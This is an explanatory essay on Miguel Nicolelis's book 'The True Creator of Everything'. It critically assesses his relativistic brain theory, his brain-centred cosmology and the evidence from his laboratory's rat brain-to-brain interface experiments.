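# Miguel Nicolelis's "The True Creator of Everything": the brain-centred universe, brainets and the warning about digital life

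## What does the book say, and how was it received?

In January 2020, Yale University Press published *The True Creator of Everything*, a book by the Brazilian neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis. The creator in the title is the brain, and Nicolelis claims that human brains, working singly and in large groups, have made everything that people know, believe and live by. He calls all of this the human universe, which includes knowledge and perceptions, myths and religions, scientific theories, art, technology and morals. The claim rests on relativistic brain theory, a theory of how brains work that is the most technical and shakiest part of the book. The later chapters are about the dangers of digital technology.

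Nicolelis came to these questions through his laboratory work at Duke University in North Carolina, where he made his name with brain-machine interfaces, which read brain activity and use it to control a device. Electrodes pick up the firing of hundreds of neurons at once, a computer model estimates from it the movement the animal intends, and a robotic limb carries the movement out. In one Duke experiment, a monkey played a video game with a joystick while its brain signals drove a robot arm that copied its movements. After a while the monkey let go of the joystick and went on playing. In a talk in southern Brazil that Brasil de Fato reported, Nicolelis said such signals were first successfully sent to a robotic device in 1998. Duke University's page *Miguel Angelo L. Nicolelis* now lists him as professor emeritus of neurobiology.

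The best-known demonstration came at the opening of the 2014 football World Cup in Brazil. Juliano Pinto, a man with complete paralysis of the lower trunk, kicked a ball while wearing a robotic exoskeleton that responded to his brain signals. The Portuguese media scholar Nelson Zagalo (2020) writes in a review on his blog, *O Verdadeiro Criador de Tudo*, that Nicolelis opens the book with this scene and dwells on how Pinto shouted that he had felt the ball, rather than shouting "goal".

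Nicolelis attaches great importance to that shout. He told the audience at the talk that after a spinal injury the brain immediately starts to forget that the body below the injury belongs to the person, and that patients could walk in the machine only after training had restored the brain's sense of having a whole body. So even a feeling as seemingly basic as having one's own leg is something the brain builds and can rebuild. One man's exclamation at an emotional moment is weak evidence on its own, but it shows how Nicolelis gets from prosthetic legs to cosmology. If the brain constructs the body it feels, he sees no reason why it should construct only the body.

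Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel laid the book's theoretical groundwork in *The Relativistic Brain*, a monograph published by Kios Press in 2015. In it they set out a theory of how the brain works and argue that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, could ever simulate one. The Nicolelis Lab describes the monograph as the "inaugural manifesto of a movement" to stress the uniqueness of human nature and to discredit predictions that machines will soon replace people. Much of the 2020 book's vocabulary, and its hostility to the idea of the brain as a computer program, comes from the monograph.

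### The argument in thirteen chapters

Nicolelis bases the book on three properties of the human brain: its plasticity, or capacity to adapt and learn; the ability of many people to synchronise their minds around a task, goal or belief; and the capacity for abstraction.

On plasticity, Zagalo quotes an interview in which Nicolelis describes blindfolding a sighted person for ten or fifteen minutes, then having them do a task with their fingertips inside a brain scanner. Nicolelis says the visual cortex already responds to touch by then. He concludes that functions can migrate across the cortex and that no area has a fixed role. The test supports the more modest claim that touch signals can reach the visual areas quickly, but not the much larger claim that any part of the cortex could take over any task.

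Nicolelis uses the term "brainet" for several brains whose activity is synchronised closely enough for them to act as one system. A "mental abstraction" is his term for a concept, such as money or the nation, that brains invent and that then guides what people think and do. In the talk that Brasil de Fato covered, he called these abstractions the mental foundation of human civilisation.

Nicolelis took the idea for his opening chapter from *The Story of Art* by the historian E. H. Gombrich, which his mother, a novelist, gave him for Christmas when he could not find a way to begin. Gombrich starts by saying that there is no such thing as Art, only artists. Nicolelis read until morning and decided that a book about physics could open with almost the same sentence: there are only people whose brains produced physical theories.

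Chapter 2 tells how such brains evolved. It opens with an invented hunt in which a band of humans kills a bison in an ambush planned well beforehand. It then traces the growth in brain volume from about 400 cubic centimetres in Lucy, the famous *Australopithecus*, to 650 in *Homo habilis* some 2.5 million years ago and a peak of 1,200 in *Homo erectus*. The Neanderthals came close to 1,600, while modern humans average about 1,270 for men and 1,130 for women. Most of the growth was in the neocortex, the folded outer layer, which makes up nearly 80 per cent of the human brain, compared with about half in most primates. The human brain accounts for 2 per cent of body weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, and Nicolelis credits meat, cooking and a smaller gut with meeting that demand.

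Nicolelis then asks what so large a brain was for. He draws on the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who plotted the size of primate social groups against the relative size of the neocortex, both on logarithmic scales, and found that the species fell along a straight line. For humans, the line gives a close social group of about 150. Nicolelis adds the work of Joseph Henrich of Harvard, who argues that culture itself became a selective pressure: people who learned well from others did better, and groups came to hold more know-how than any one member could. The small-brained hominids of the Indonesian island of Flores, who probably cooked with fire and made stone tools, fit Henrich's account better than a theory based on brain size alone. Nicolelis agrees with most of this but insists that the wiring of individual brains made collective brains possible.

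Nicolelis's survey is fairly conventional, and none of the research in it is his own. He also concedes that brains, language and social life probably each drove the others, so Dunbar's line doesn't show that big groups produced big brains. He doesn't need that claim for the book, only a brain that was social from early on, because the later chapters depend on brains acting together.

In the Yale edition, chapters 3 to 6 take up about a hundred pages, a third of the main text. They cover information, fields, relativistic brain theory and the argument that the brain is not a Turing machine. Chapter 7 covers brainets. Chapters 8 to 10 set out what Nicolelis calls a "braincentric cosmology", in which space, time and mathematics are themselves products of the brain. Chapter 11 is about the harm that groups can do when an idea spreads among them like an infection. Chapter 12 is about what he calls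 an addiction to digital logic, and chapter 13 is about a choice between self-annihilation and immortality. A reader could reject the physics of chapters 4 and 5 and still accept much of what follows, since people plainly do coordinate around shared beliefs, whatever role magnetic fields play in their brains.

The American edition has 356 numbered pages, including a bibliography of about 25 pages. It has a six-page preface by Nicolelis and an epilogue, but no afterword. The edition sold in Portugal has no preface, but a seven-page afterword follows the epilogue. The similar length suggests that the publisher may have moved the preface to the back, though the contents list would fit new text written for Portuguese readers just as well. Crítica published the Brazilian edition, which has 591 pages, in 2020. ICL's *Programa de curso Miguel Nicolelis* (2022), a course syllabus, includes this edition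 in its reading list. The Brazilian edition may explain why some online accounts, relying on a Brazilian magazine article, say that the book appeared on 10 August 2020. Nicolelis's publication record at Duke and the publisher both give the date as 7 January 2020.

### Relativistic brain theory

The blog post *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016) explains the reasoning behind the monograph's theory. The reasoning starts with two kinds of information.

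The first is Shannon information, after Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded the mathematical theory of communication in the 1940s. It measures how much uncertainty a message removes. If a source sends message *i* with probability pᵢ, the average information per message, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss gives one bit of information, and a choice among four equally likely options gives two. The number of bits doesn't depend on what the outcome means, so a fair coin toss gives one bit whether it settles a bet or starts a war.

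Nicolelis and Cicurel call the second kind Gödelian information, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Gödelian information is continuous and carries meaning, and, unlike a computer file, it can't be copied out of the living tissue that holds it and stored elsewhere. Pinto's kick can illustrate both kinds, though the illustration is not Nicolelis's own. If a sensor in the foot of the exoskeleton reports either "contact" or "no contact", that report is Shannon information, one bit at most. Nicolelis would call Pinto's experience of feeling his foot meet the ball Gödelian.

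Nicolelis and Cicurel describe the brain as both digital and analogue. In their account, the digital side consists of spikes, the brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses that neurons use to signal to one another. Currents in the brain also produce electromagnetic fields, which vary smoothly and overlap. Nicolelis and Cicurel treat these fields as the analogue side and locate sensation, dreaming and consciousness there.

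A solenoid is a coil of wire that produces a magnetic field when a current runs through it. The brain's white matter consists of bundles of long nerve fibres that link distant regions, and Nicolelis and Cicurel propose that these bundles act as "biological solenoids". The title of the book's fifth chapter gives the strength of the resulting field as one picotesla, a millionth of a millionth of a tesla. On their account, the combined field acts back on the neurons and alters their networks, so that distant regions of cortex work as one continuous whole. They offer this as a solution to the binding problem, the question of how colour, sound, touch and memory, which different parts of the brain process, combine into a single experience.

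Nicolelis calls the brain "relativistic" because he holds that what a person perceives depends on the brain's own point of view and history. In his account, the brain keeps an internal model of the body and its surroundings from before birth. It judges each new signal against that model, rather than simply receiving it, and then revises the model.

The spikes and the white matter are textbook neuroscience. The brain's faint magnetic fields are also well established: magnetoencephalography, a standard research technique, records them around the head with very sensitive detectors, at strengths of around a picotesla or below. The idea that the brain predicts its input from an internal model has wide support too, including from many researchers with no interest in magnetic fields. The links between these ideas are conjecture. No measurement of a working biological solenoid supports the proposals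 that fibre bundles act as coils, that their field is strong enough to change what neurons do, and that it binds the cortex together.

The argument for looking to fields in the first place is also weaker than it seems. According to the blog post, Nicolelis and Cicurel reason that if the mind emerges from the brain, and is more than chemistry or the firing of neurons, it must use one of the four forces of physics, and electromagnetism is by far the most likely. They are right about electromagnetism, but chemistry and the firing of neurons are electromagnetic too, so choosing that force gives no reason to prefer a brain-wide field to the ordinary signals between cells. That preference depends on their premise that firing isn't enough.

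The most serious problem is that the magnetic field is so weak. Published criticism of the solenoids by neuroscientists is hard to find, but the problem follows from elementary physics. The Earth's magnetic field, at about 50 microteslas, is some fifty million times stronger than the picotesla of the chapter title. A 3-tesla hospital scanner is three trillion times stronger, and patients lie inside it thinking and talking as usual. Nicolelis could correctly answer that a steady field does little to a neuron and that only a changing one drives currents. But a uniform field B that changes over time creates an electric field of only (r/2) × dB/dt at a distance r from the centre of the region it fills. For one picotesla oscillating forty times a second, at r = 5 centimetres, that is about six trillionths of a volt per metre. Experiments on brain tissue find effects on the timing of spikes at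 fields from roughly a tenth of a volt per metre upwards, which is more than ten billion times as strong. Even if the magnetic field were a thousand times stronger deep in the tissue, the electric field would still be about ten million times too weak. Doctors can make neurons fire with magnetic pulses through the skull, but those pulses are of the order of a tesla.

There is better evidence for electric fields acting at short range. Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain's Electric Fields* describes 2019 work from Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University, which found that activity in mouse brain tissue could affect other tissue without synapses, the junctions through which neurons normally communicate. This effect, called ephaptic coupling, makes it harder to dismiss all of the brain's fields as mere by-products of neural activity. But Durand's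 result concerns fields between cells, not fields from coils of white matter, and it leaves open whether such effects could link a whole cortex.

Other researchers share Nicolelis and Cicurel's broader idea. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, presents the brain's electromagnetic field as the physical seat of consciousness, a theory he first published in 2000, and lists several others who reached similar views around the same time. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a 2021 survey, treats these theories as a family and explains that they appeal because the fields of millions of neurons combine into one physical thing, which seems a natural basis for unified experience. The survey also reports the argument that outside fields don't disrupt the mind because the conductive fluid around the brain screens them out. That is reasonable for electric fields, but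 slow magnetic fields pass through tissue almost unhindered, so the argument doesn't help a theory that relies on magnetic fields measured in picoteslas.

Gödelian information has its own difficulty. Shannon's mathematics is not confined to on-off signals. In any real analogue channel, noise limits how finely a receiver can tell one level from the next, and the Shannon–Hartley formula gives the most bits per second such a channel can carry:

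C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies the channel passes and S/N the power of the signal relative to the noise. With B at 100 hertz and a signal fifteen times as powerful as the noise, C is 400 bits per second. Brain tissue is noisy, so being analogue doesn't by itself put information beyond the reach of bits. What survives is the point about meaning, and there Nicolelis and Cicurel are on firmer ground, since Shannon left meaning out on purpose. Yet a gap in Shannon's theory is not the discovery of a second substance, and since Gödelian information by definition resists being put into formal terms, it is hard to see how a laboratory would detect more or less of it.

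To their credit, Nicolelis and Cicurel offered their theory for testing. Danaylov (2015), in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, the page for a ninety-minute podcast interview, mentions 23 predictions that others could use to falsify it. The blog post describes two of them. The biological coils should stop working in deep sleep, coma and anaesthesia, and more complex animal brains should need more white matter. Neither would settle much, because every theory of the brain expects large-scale signalling to change under anaesthesia, and a bigger brain needs more white matter to connect its parts whether or not that white matter also acts as a magnet. A more informative test would alter the magnetic field without altering the spikes and check whether perception changed.

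### Reception

The advance praise for Nicolelis's *The True Creator of Everything* comes from five neuroscientists: Jon Kaas of Vanderbilt, Gordon Shepherd of Yale, Ron Frostig of the University of California, Irvine, Marshall Hussain Shuler of Johns Hopkins and Asif Ghazanfar of Princeton. Shepherd saw in the book a new Enlightenment in which "the human brain is the measure of all things". Kaas found its scope impressive and thought it encouraged readers to consider what counts as reality. Frostig addressed the science most directly, saying that Nicolelis's descriptions "expand and transcend current thinking in neuroscience".

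Publishers solicit such lines to sell books, and some of these came from friends. Nicolelis dedicates the book to the teachers who showed him the brain's different faces, including Kaas and Cicurel. In a Book DNA recommendation of *The True Creator of Everything*, "Gordon", apparently Shepherd, recalls a young Nicolelis, newly arrived from Brazil, asking his advice on which laboratory to join. These ties don't make the praise insincere, but nobody on the jacket vouches for the claims about solenoids or picotesla magnetic fields, and the endorsements don't show that the profession has accepted the theory.

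Searches of Kirkus, Publishers Weekly and the Portuguese-language press turned up only one independent review, Zagalo's blog post of 13 September 2020, although *Choice*, the American library journal, and the scientific journals may have published others. Zagalo enjoyed the decades of experiments and thought Nicolelis had added a working account of the brain to an old philosophical idea. But he questioned how new the idea was, wanted to know what the world outside the brain consists of, and found the forecasts about digital media careless. On Goodreads, where the same review appears, another reader warned that the book is dense and takes some time to read.

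Pacífico and Dantas (2023) reviewed the monograph in the journal of a medical school in north-eastern Brazil, the Faculdade de Medicina de Olinda. They call it elegant and accessible and recommend it to health students, partly because Nicolelis and Cicurel extend the theory to neurological and psychiatric illness. They also say that the theory needs extensive experiments, which could confirm or refute it. Philosophers have begun to discuss parts of the work as well. Piauí (2025), in *M. Nicolelis e I. Zizek*, discusses Nicolelis's evolutionary argument alongside one by the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek. Much of the article's opening is about cartoons in which people merge with machines.

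## In what sense does the brain create the universe?

*The True Creator of Everything* opens with a joke on Genesis. The creator orders that there be light and, after a short silence, decrees that it be E = mc². In chapter 1, Nicolelis then argues seriously, in under ten pages, that the brain creates the universe. Penguin Livros offers this chapter as a free sample of the Portuguese edition.

Nicolelis starts from the claim that the cosmos, whatever it is like in itself, offers a brain only "potential information", raw material that an intelligent observer can turn into knowledge. That knowledge helps the observer cope with a changing environment and so keep taking in more information. He treats protons, galaxies, stones and cats as descriptions of this raw material, with names and meanings that brains supplied for convenience. On this view, people created both physics and mathematics. Unlike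 information in Shannon's theory, which is measured in bits, potential information has no unit or formula, so no one can calculate how much of it a stone contains.

Nicolelis applies Gombrich's line about Art and artists to physics. In his view, Physics with a capital P is only a collection of mental constructions from the brains of Thales, Galileo, Newton, Einstein and many others. He points out that we still name the laws after people, as in Kepler's laws and Maxwell's equations.

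The names prove little, since Halley's comet is named after Halley and he didn't make it. Independent discovery also weakens the comparison with art. Newton and Leibniz each worked out the calculus without the other, and scientists quite often arrive at the same result separately. That is hard to explain if a theory is as much a personal creation as the Sistine ceiling, which nobody else would have painted if Michelangelo had died young.

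For further support, Nicolelis quotes his friend Marcelo Gleiser, a Brazilian theoretical physicist at Dartmouth College. Gleiser writes in *The Island of Knowledge* that mass and charge don't exist in themselves, only as part of a story that humans construct to describe the natural world.

Nicolelis imagines Mr Spock, the Vulcan from *Star Trek*, landing on Earth and finding a way to talk to us. He thinks Spock's theories, and even his elementary concepts, would very probably be completely different from ours, because his brain would be the product of another planet's evolution and culture. He adds that neither account would be more accurate, and that each would be the best approximation that one kind of organic intelligence had managed.

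A Vulcan theory of gravity would plausibly use different concepts from a human one, but that doesn't mean the two would be equally accurate. Two human theories of gravity already differ in accuracy. Newton's doesn't explain a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but Einstein's does. A Vulcan theory that missed this drift would be wrong by the same amount, whatever sort of brain produced it.

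### Descriptions of the world, or the world

The claim that the brain created the universe may mean only that brains make our descriptions of the universe (the modest reading), or that the universe itself also depends on brains (the strong reading).

Most of chapter 1 fits the modest reading. Nicolelis calls physics the best and most accurate account so far of the natural world that exists "out there", and an account can be accurate only if there is something for it to describe. He ends the chapter with light that escaped some 400,000 years after the Big Bang and travelled until it reached beings on a small bluish rock who longed to understand it. In this story, the light was travelling for billions of years before any brain existed.

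He was just as careful in an interview filmed around 2016, The Mind of the Universe's *Miguel Nicolelis*. He defined the human universe as the sum of everything that every human brain has processed or ever will process. He said "there must have been" something like the big bang, and he called the mind the centre of the universe "at least for our reference". Yale's description of his book puts the brain at the centre of "humanity's universe", and the first lesson of his ICL course presents the brain as the epicentre of the human universe.

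The strong reading draws support mainly from Nicolelis's rhetoric, such as the title and the passage in which the brain looks back on its works and sees that it has created a whole new universe. In the interview he also compared the universe to an empty canvas and the brain to its painter. That image fits poorly with potential information, because an empty canvas hardly limits what the painter does, whereas even potential information is supposed to affect what the observer concludes.

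Mass shows how far apart the readings are. On the modest reading, people invented the concept, and the history bears this out. Newton thought of mass as the quantity of matter in a body, while physicists now tie it to the energy a body has at rest. A Vulcan might manage the solar system without it. Human textbooks give the speed of a planet on a circular orbit as

v = √(GM/r)

where M is the mass of the Sun, r is the planet's distance from it and G is the gravitational constant. Spock could use a single number k instead of GM, call it the Sun's pull, and never ask what it is made up of. He would get it from the Earth, which is 150 million kilometres from the Sun and moves at 29.8 kilometres a second, so that k = rv², or about 1.33 × 10²⁰ in metres and seconds. Putting in the distance of Mars, 228 million kilometres, he would find that Mars moves at about 24 kilometres a second. So would we.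 Human astronomers in fact often work with the combined number, because they know it far more precisely than they know G or M alone.

On the strong reading, whatever makes Mars travel at 24 kilometres a second rather than 50 also depends on brains. But in Nicolelis's own history of the Earth, dust fused into a planet orbiting a star some five billion years ago. Gravity did this long before anyone existed to form the concept of mass, and he gives no argument that the process required an observer.

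The example also counts against the idea that alien physics would be completely different, because Spock's k and our GM translate into each other exactly and the two theories give the same orbits. Gleiser is more guarded here than the friend who quotes him. In *Is Math Reading the Mind of God?*, a short lecture for an online course, he says that he leans towards mathematics being a construction of our minds and that aliens might have a very different kind. But he allows that they might reach similar results with it, and he concludes that some of mathematics is discovered and some invented.

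### Einstein and Tagore

To show what is at stake, Nicolelis reproduces a conversation of July 1930 between Albert Einstein and the Indian poet Rabindranath Tagore. Bolles (2004) describes the meeting in *Einstein Defiant*. Tagore visited Einstein at his summer house in Caputh, near Berlin. Tagore spoke no German and Einstein's English was weak, so Tagore's secretary translated and took notes. Einstein's son-in-law also took notes and, to Einstein's displeasure, published an account in the New York Times. The wording is therefore not quite reliable, but the two men's positions are clear enough.

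Einstein, the realist, agreed that the Apollo Belvedere, a classical statue, would no longer be beautiful if there were no people. But he believed that Pythagoras's theorem is approximately true whether or not humans exist, and he admitted that he couldn't prove this, saying "that is my religion". To support his view, he gave the example of a table in an empty house. We assume the table stays where it is because this connects our experiences in a sensible way. One could add a burning candle to the example. If the candle is shorter when the owner comes home, the easiest explanation is that it went on burning while nobody was looking.

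Tagore said that a table exists outside the individual mind but not outside the universal mind, so he didn't think that people make tables up. In his view, science removes the limits of particular people and arrives at what he called the mind of the Universal Man, and a truth with no relation to the human mind would be nothing to us. He imagined a mind for which things happen only in time, like notes in music, and said that Pythagorean geometry could have no meaning for it, just as literature doesn't exist for a moth that eats the paper it's printed on.

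Times Higher Education's *The mathematician and the mystic* quotes a version in which Tagore goes further, saying that "the world apart from us does not exist". The text that Zagalo copies from Nicolelis's book lacks that sentence, though even there Tagore says that what we perceive as a table would vanish along with the mind.

Einstein's word "approximately" matters because Pythagoras's theorem is exact only on a flat surface. A walk from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it, and back to the pole traces a triangle with three right angles and sides of about 10,000 kilometres each. By the theorem, one of those sides should be about 14,100 kilometres. So we have to measure a particular space to find out whether the theorem describes it, and according to Einstein's own theory, real space is slightly curved. The musical mind Tagore imagined would have no use for the theorem,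 but that wouldn't make the theorem false or change the length of the walk.

Tagore is an awkward ally for Nicolelis because he relied on a universal mind to explain how a table continues to exist in an empty house. Nicolelis has only individual human brains, so when nobody is there, the table's existence has to depend on potential information, and it is unclear what that is. This comes close to conceding Einstein's point that the table exists whether or not anyone perceives it.

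### Space, time and a theory of everything

Nicolelis doesn't want his argument to belittle physicists, and he compliments them as talented neuroscientists who have explored the deepest workings of the mind. But he tells them that they will never complete a Theory of Everything, a single theory covering all the fundamental forces, without a comprehensive theory of the human mind. Brains would produce such a theory, so it would be incomplete if it ignored them.

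Nicolelis expects most physicists to object, and they would have a point. The name "theory of everything" is somewhat exaggerated. Such a theory would cover particles, forces and spacetime, but it wouldn't need to explain how people came to think of it, which is a question for neuroscience and history.

Quantum mechanics is the best place to look for an exception, because its textbook form gives measurement a special role. Bolles notes that Tagore's reply to Einstein, "Truth is realized through man", resembles what the physicist Niels Bohr might have said in his own long argument with Einstein about quantum theory. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner went further and suggested that measurement needs a conscious observer, an idea he later gave up. Most working physicists think a detector that leaves a record is enough for a measurement, even if no brain is present.

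Nicolelis counts space and time among the things we can fully understand only by bringing the human brain to the foreground. The title of chapter 9, "Building a Universe with Space, Time, and Mathematics", presents all three as mental abstractions from which brains build the rest. This is very plausible as a claim about experience, since nobody has a sense organ for time and the brain has to work out how long things take from the changes it registers.

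The claim is much harder to defend if it is about what clocks measure. The atomic clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks at ground level, as relativity predicts, and engineers have to correct for it. Although a brain worked out the prediction, the satellite clocks run faster with no brain on board.

Some physicists suspect that space and time are built from something more basic. A Templeton Foundation article describes one such proposal, causal set theory, which starts from events that have no place or date. The events are linked only by cause and effect, and the growing network of links generates spacetime. The theory's supporters are proud that it predicted the accelerating expansion of the universe about ten years before astronomers observed it. The events are not mental, so even if space and time turn out not to be fundamental, it won't follow that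 brains made them.

### Why mathematics works

Galileo wrote that the universe "is written in the language of mathematics", a line that Tallis (2023) uses as an epigraph in *Mathematics and the book of nature*. If he was right, it is no surprise that mathematics works in physics, but if people invented mathematics, its success needs explaining. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (Wigner, 1960) is the classic statement of this problem. It observes that Newton could check his law of gravity only to within about 4 per cent, yet the law proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of one per cent.

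Nicolelis doesn't mention Wigner in chapter 1, but his premises imply an answer to Wigner's question of why mathematics describes the world so well. The same brain produces both the mathematics and the picture of the universe that the mathematics fits, so we should expect some fit. The brain is also limited in what it can invent, because evolution shaped it in this world. In the Mind of the Universe interview, he describes its cells as continuously adapting to "the statistics of their outside world". On this account, mathematics works because brains that had to survive in this world produced it.

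Good evidence supports Nicolelis on simple arithmetic. In the Kavli Foundation's *The Brain or the Universe*, the neuroscientist Brian Butterworth argues that brains evolved a system for detecting and comparing the number of objects in a group. Monkeys have a similar brain area for this. Even the guppy, a small fish, has one system for up to four objects and another for larger sets. Humans added symbols and developed the rest. Butterworth thinks that numbers describe the universe and needn't be part of it, because a number can't cause anything.

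But the guppies are also evidence against Nicolelis's argument. If number sense helps fish as well as monkeys and people, the likely reason is that the world contains separate things worth counting, as Vulcan presumably does too. Evolution also explains too little, because judging the size of a shoal or a rival band well would have helped an animal survive, but getting gravity right to one part in a million would not.

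The idea that the brain supplies both sides of the match is less convincing, because physicists use mathematics to predict things nobody has observed yet. Gleiser calls it "really amazing" that symmetry arguments have predicted particles. In 1962, for instance, Murray Gell-Mann saw a gap in a symmetrical pattern of known particles and predicted the particle that would fill it, including its approximate mass. Experimenters at Brookhaven found it in 1964. Human brains supplied the pattern and designed the detector, but they didn't determine what it would detect.

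### How much of this is new?

Zagalo doubted that the book was as new as Nicolelis claimed, and traced its main idea, that the brain creates everything, back to Plato's cave. He thought this idea connects Plato, Descartes and Gödel, and he found it hard to believe that anyone today doubts that the brain models and filters reality.

The link to Descartes has some basis. Dauben, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, treats him as the first to make progress on how mind and body connect and how mathematics relates to both. Gödel is an odder choice. Zagalo reports that Nicolelis draws on Gödel to deny that mathematics or physics can explain anything beyond what a brain can grasp. But Gödel believed that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks of them, and his theorem is about the limits of formal systems, not whether mathematics depends on brains.

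Nicolelis prefers to cite Kant. In a talk covered by Brasil de Fato, he credited Kant with the view that the only reality tangible to us is the one the human mind creates, and added that we will never know what really exists outside. Kant did argue, in 1781, that space and time are forms the human mind brings to experience, and that we can't know things as they are in themselves. But he didn't place those forms in the brain, with good reason. A brain is an object in space with a history in time, so it is hard to see how brains could produce space and time.

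The German historian of philosophy Eduard Zeller made this complaint about Schopenhauer in the 1870s, and it applies at least as well to Nicolelis, whose evidence is all about neurons, fossils and millions of years of evolution. His argument requires those to be real in the ordinary way from the start. The modest reading avoids the circle, since a real brain can describe a real world.

Twentieth-century philosophers had a similar dispute that didn't involve the brain. Nelson Goodman argued in the 1970s that people make worlds by making descriptions, and his critic Israel Scheffler asked whether we had made the stars. Goodman said that in a sense we had, much as we made the constellations, by deciding which parts of the sky belong together. Nicolelis's remark about protons, stones and cats is close to Goodman's view and is open to the same objection, that the stars people grouped as the Great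 Bear were shining before anyone grouped them.

Zagalo's other question was what the reality outside us is made of, if all we have is the brain's simulation of it. Nicolelis's only answer is "potential information", which is open to an objection that the science writer John Horgan makes to other theories. Horgan (2023), in *The Rise of Neo-Geocentrism*, calls mind-centred theories throwbacks to the time when people put the Earth at the centre of everything. Nicolelis almost invites the comparison in the interview, where he lists the successive centres of the universe, from the Earth to the Sun, the Milky Way and the big bang, and ends with the human brain. Horgan's more specific complaint, in an earlier version of the essay for Scientific American, is that information can be defined as a system's capacity to surprise an observer. If so, the world can't have consisted of information before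 there were observers.

The word "potential" is presumably meant to deal with this, and it may succeed, but only by conceding a good deal to realism. Something outside the brain must differ between the place where people see a stone and the place where they see a cat, or they would have no reason to see one and not the other. If there are such differences, the world has a structure of its own before any brain interprets it, which is most of what a realist like Einstein wanted. If there are none, the brain has nothing outside itself to work from, and it is a mystery why Newton and Leibniz, or a guppy and a monkey, should ever agree.

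Zagalo partly gives up on the question because nobody can get outside their own brain to look, but he may be giving up too soon. Nobody can see or feel a neutrino either, yet physicists have been detecting them in tanks of liquid since the 1950s. The first counts matched their theories, but later they found only about a third of the neutrinos they expected from the Sun and had to change the theory.

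## What are brainets, and what evidence is there for them?

Nicolelis uses "brainet" both for rats whose brains are connected by a cable and for whole societies that share a belief. The animal work came first, in three studies of linked brains that his laboratory published between 2013 and 2015. Much of the authority of the book's account of history comes from these studies, so it matters what passed between the animals' brains.

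### Two rats and a cable

In the first study, published in 2013 as *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*, Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues connected pairs of rats. One rat, the encoder, saw a light come on above one of two levers and pressed that lever for a sip of water. Electrodes recorded neurons in its motor cortex, the region that controls movement. A computer counted the spikes, compared the count with an average from earlier trials, and converted the difference into a number of electrical pulses. It sent these pulses to the motor cortex of a second rat, the decoder, in another box. The decoder had to press the same lever without a light to guide it.

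The encoders chose correctly in about 96 per cent of trials and the decoders in 64 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second experiment, the encoder used its whiskers to judge whether a gap was wide or narrow, and the decoder matched its choice 62 per cent of the time. That figure hardly changed when the encoder was in Natal, in Brazil, and the decoder was at Duke. When the researchers unplugged the stimulating cable, the decoders' accuracy dropped to chance, so they had been relying on the pulses and not on a stray sound or smell.

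WRVO (2013) reported that Bijan Pesaran of New York University would "really be impressed" by a better success rate, and Shannon's measure shows why. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, a choice between two levers with accuracy p conveys

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per trial. At 64 per cent, that is about 0.06 bits, or some three bits over a whole session of 48 trials. In training, when the pulses came from a machine and no other rat was involved, the decoders reached 79 per cent, which is about 0.25 bits. Using another rat's brain as the source therefore cost roughly three-quarters of the information.

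The training drew the sharpest criticism. Before connecting any rats, the team had trained the decoder rats to press the right lever after a long train of pulses and the left lever after a single pulse. In Science News' *Rats do tasks while connected brain-to-brain*, Uri Hasson of Princeton said that a decoder might just be linking a zap with one lever and no zap with the other, as trained. *Mind meld rats* (2013), on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, made the same point and suggested that an electrode clipped to the rat's ear would have worked better. It also objected that nobody had tried sending the pulses to a different part of the cortex.

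Eric Thomson, a member of Nicolelis's laboratory, replied in the comments that he expected almost any region to work, and that the paper had never claimed otherwise. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it raises a problem for the idea of a brainet. If the pulses would work equally well in the auditory cortex, the decoder has learned a code, and there is no reason to think it receives anything like the encoder's intention. Mikhail Lebedev, a co-author, answered that neurons always respond to electrical stimuli, whatever their source. That is true, but a buzzer wired to the encoder's electrodes would also produce electrical signals in the decoder's brain, through its ears.

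Nicolelis had a partial answer to Hasson. He told The Tech (*In a first, experiment links brains of two rats*, 2013) that the signal in the experiment differed from the one in training. The number of pulses did vary from trial to trial. The decoders pressed the right lever more often as the number rose, and most switched to it between 41 and 60 pulses. They had learned two signals but responded to a graded range, which is a modest step beyond their training.

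The encoder also got extra water whenever the decoder chose correctly. After the decoder made a mistake, the encoder in the lever task responded sooner, in about 15 seconds instead of 21, and its neural signal stood out more clearly from the noise. Pais-Vieira and colleagues took this as a sign that the two animals had become a more complex system, and Gizmodo quoted Nicolelis calling the pair "a new central nervous system made of two brains". But missing out on the extra water would be enough to explain the change. The effect on the signal was also only just statistically significant, and the quicker response didn't appear in the whisker task. The team argued that recorded signals couldn't have produced the same behaviour, because the rats' response times changed once they were paired, but giving the decoder rats recorded signals would have been a much better test.

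The groups were small, with three encoders and four decoders in one experiment and two encoders and five decoders in the other. The paper refers to "successful" sessions, which suggests that the averages leave out some failed sessions. In Scientific American's *Bringing on the Borg rats?*, the neuroscience blogger Scicurious proposed a more demanding experiment in which researchers would teach one rat to fear a place, transmit the resulting pattern of brain activity to an untrained rat, and see whether the second rat froze there too. Andrew Schwartz, a leading researcher on brain-machine interfaces, wanted a continuous range of values instead of a two-way choice, according to Scientific American's *Brain to Brain*.

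Ron Frostig, who later endorsed the book, was far more enthusiastic. He told The Tech that it was "an amazing paper" and a "beautiful proof of principle" that information could pass between brains in real time. He didn't regard it as telepathy, and described what passed as something like the impulse to act. He is right that information got through, but his description of it is harder to accept if, as Thomson expects, the pulses would work almost anywhere.

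The paper ends by speculating that a grid of connected brains could solve problems that no Turing machine can. Specialists interviewed for Cossins's *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Rats* thought the idea of organic computing was far-fetched, and Thomson said he wouldn't assert it himself. The experiment provides no evidence either way, because an ordinary computer did all the translation between the two animals.

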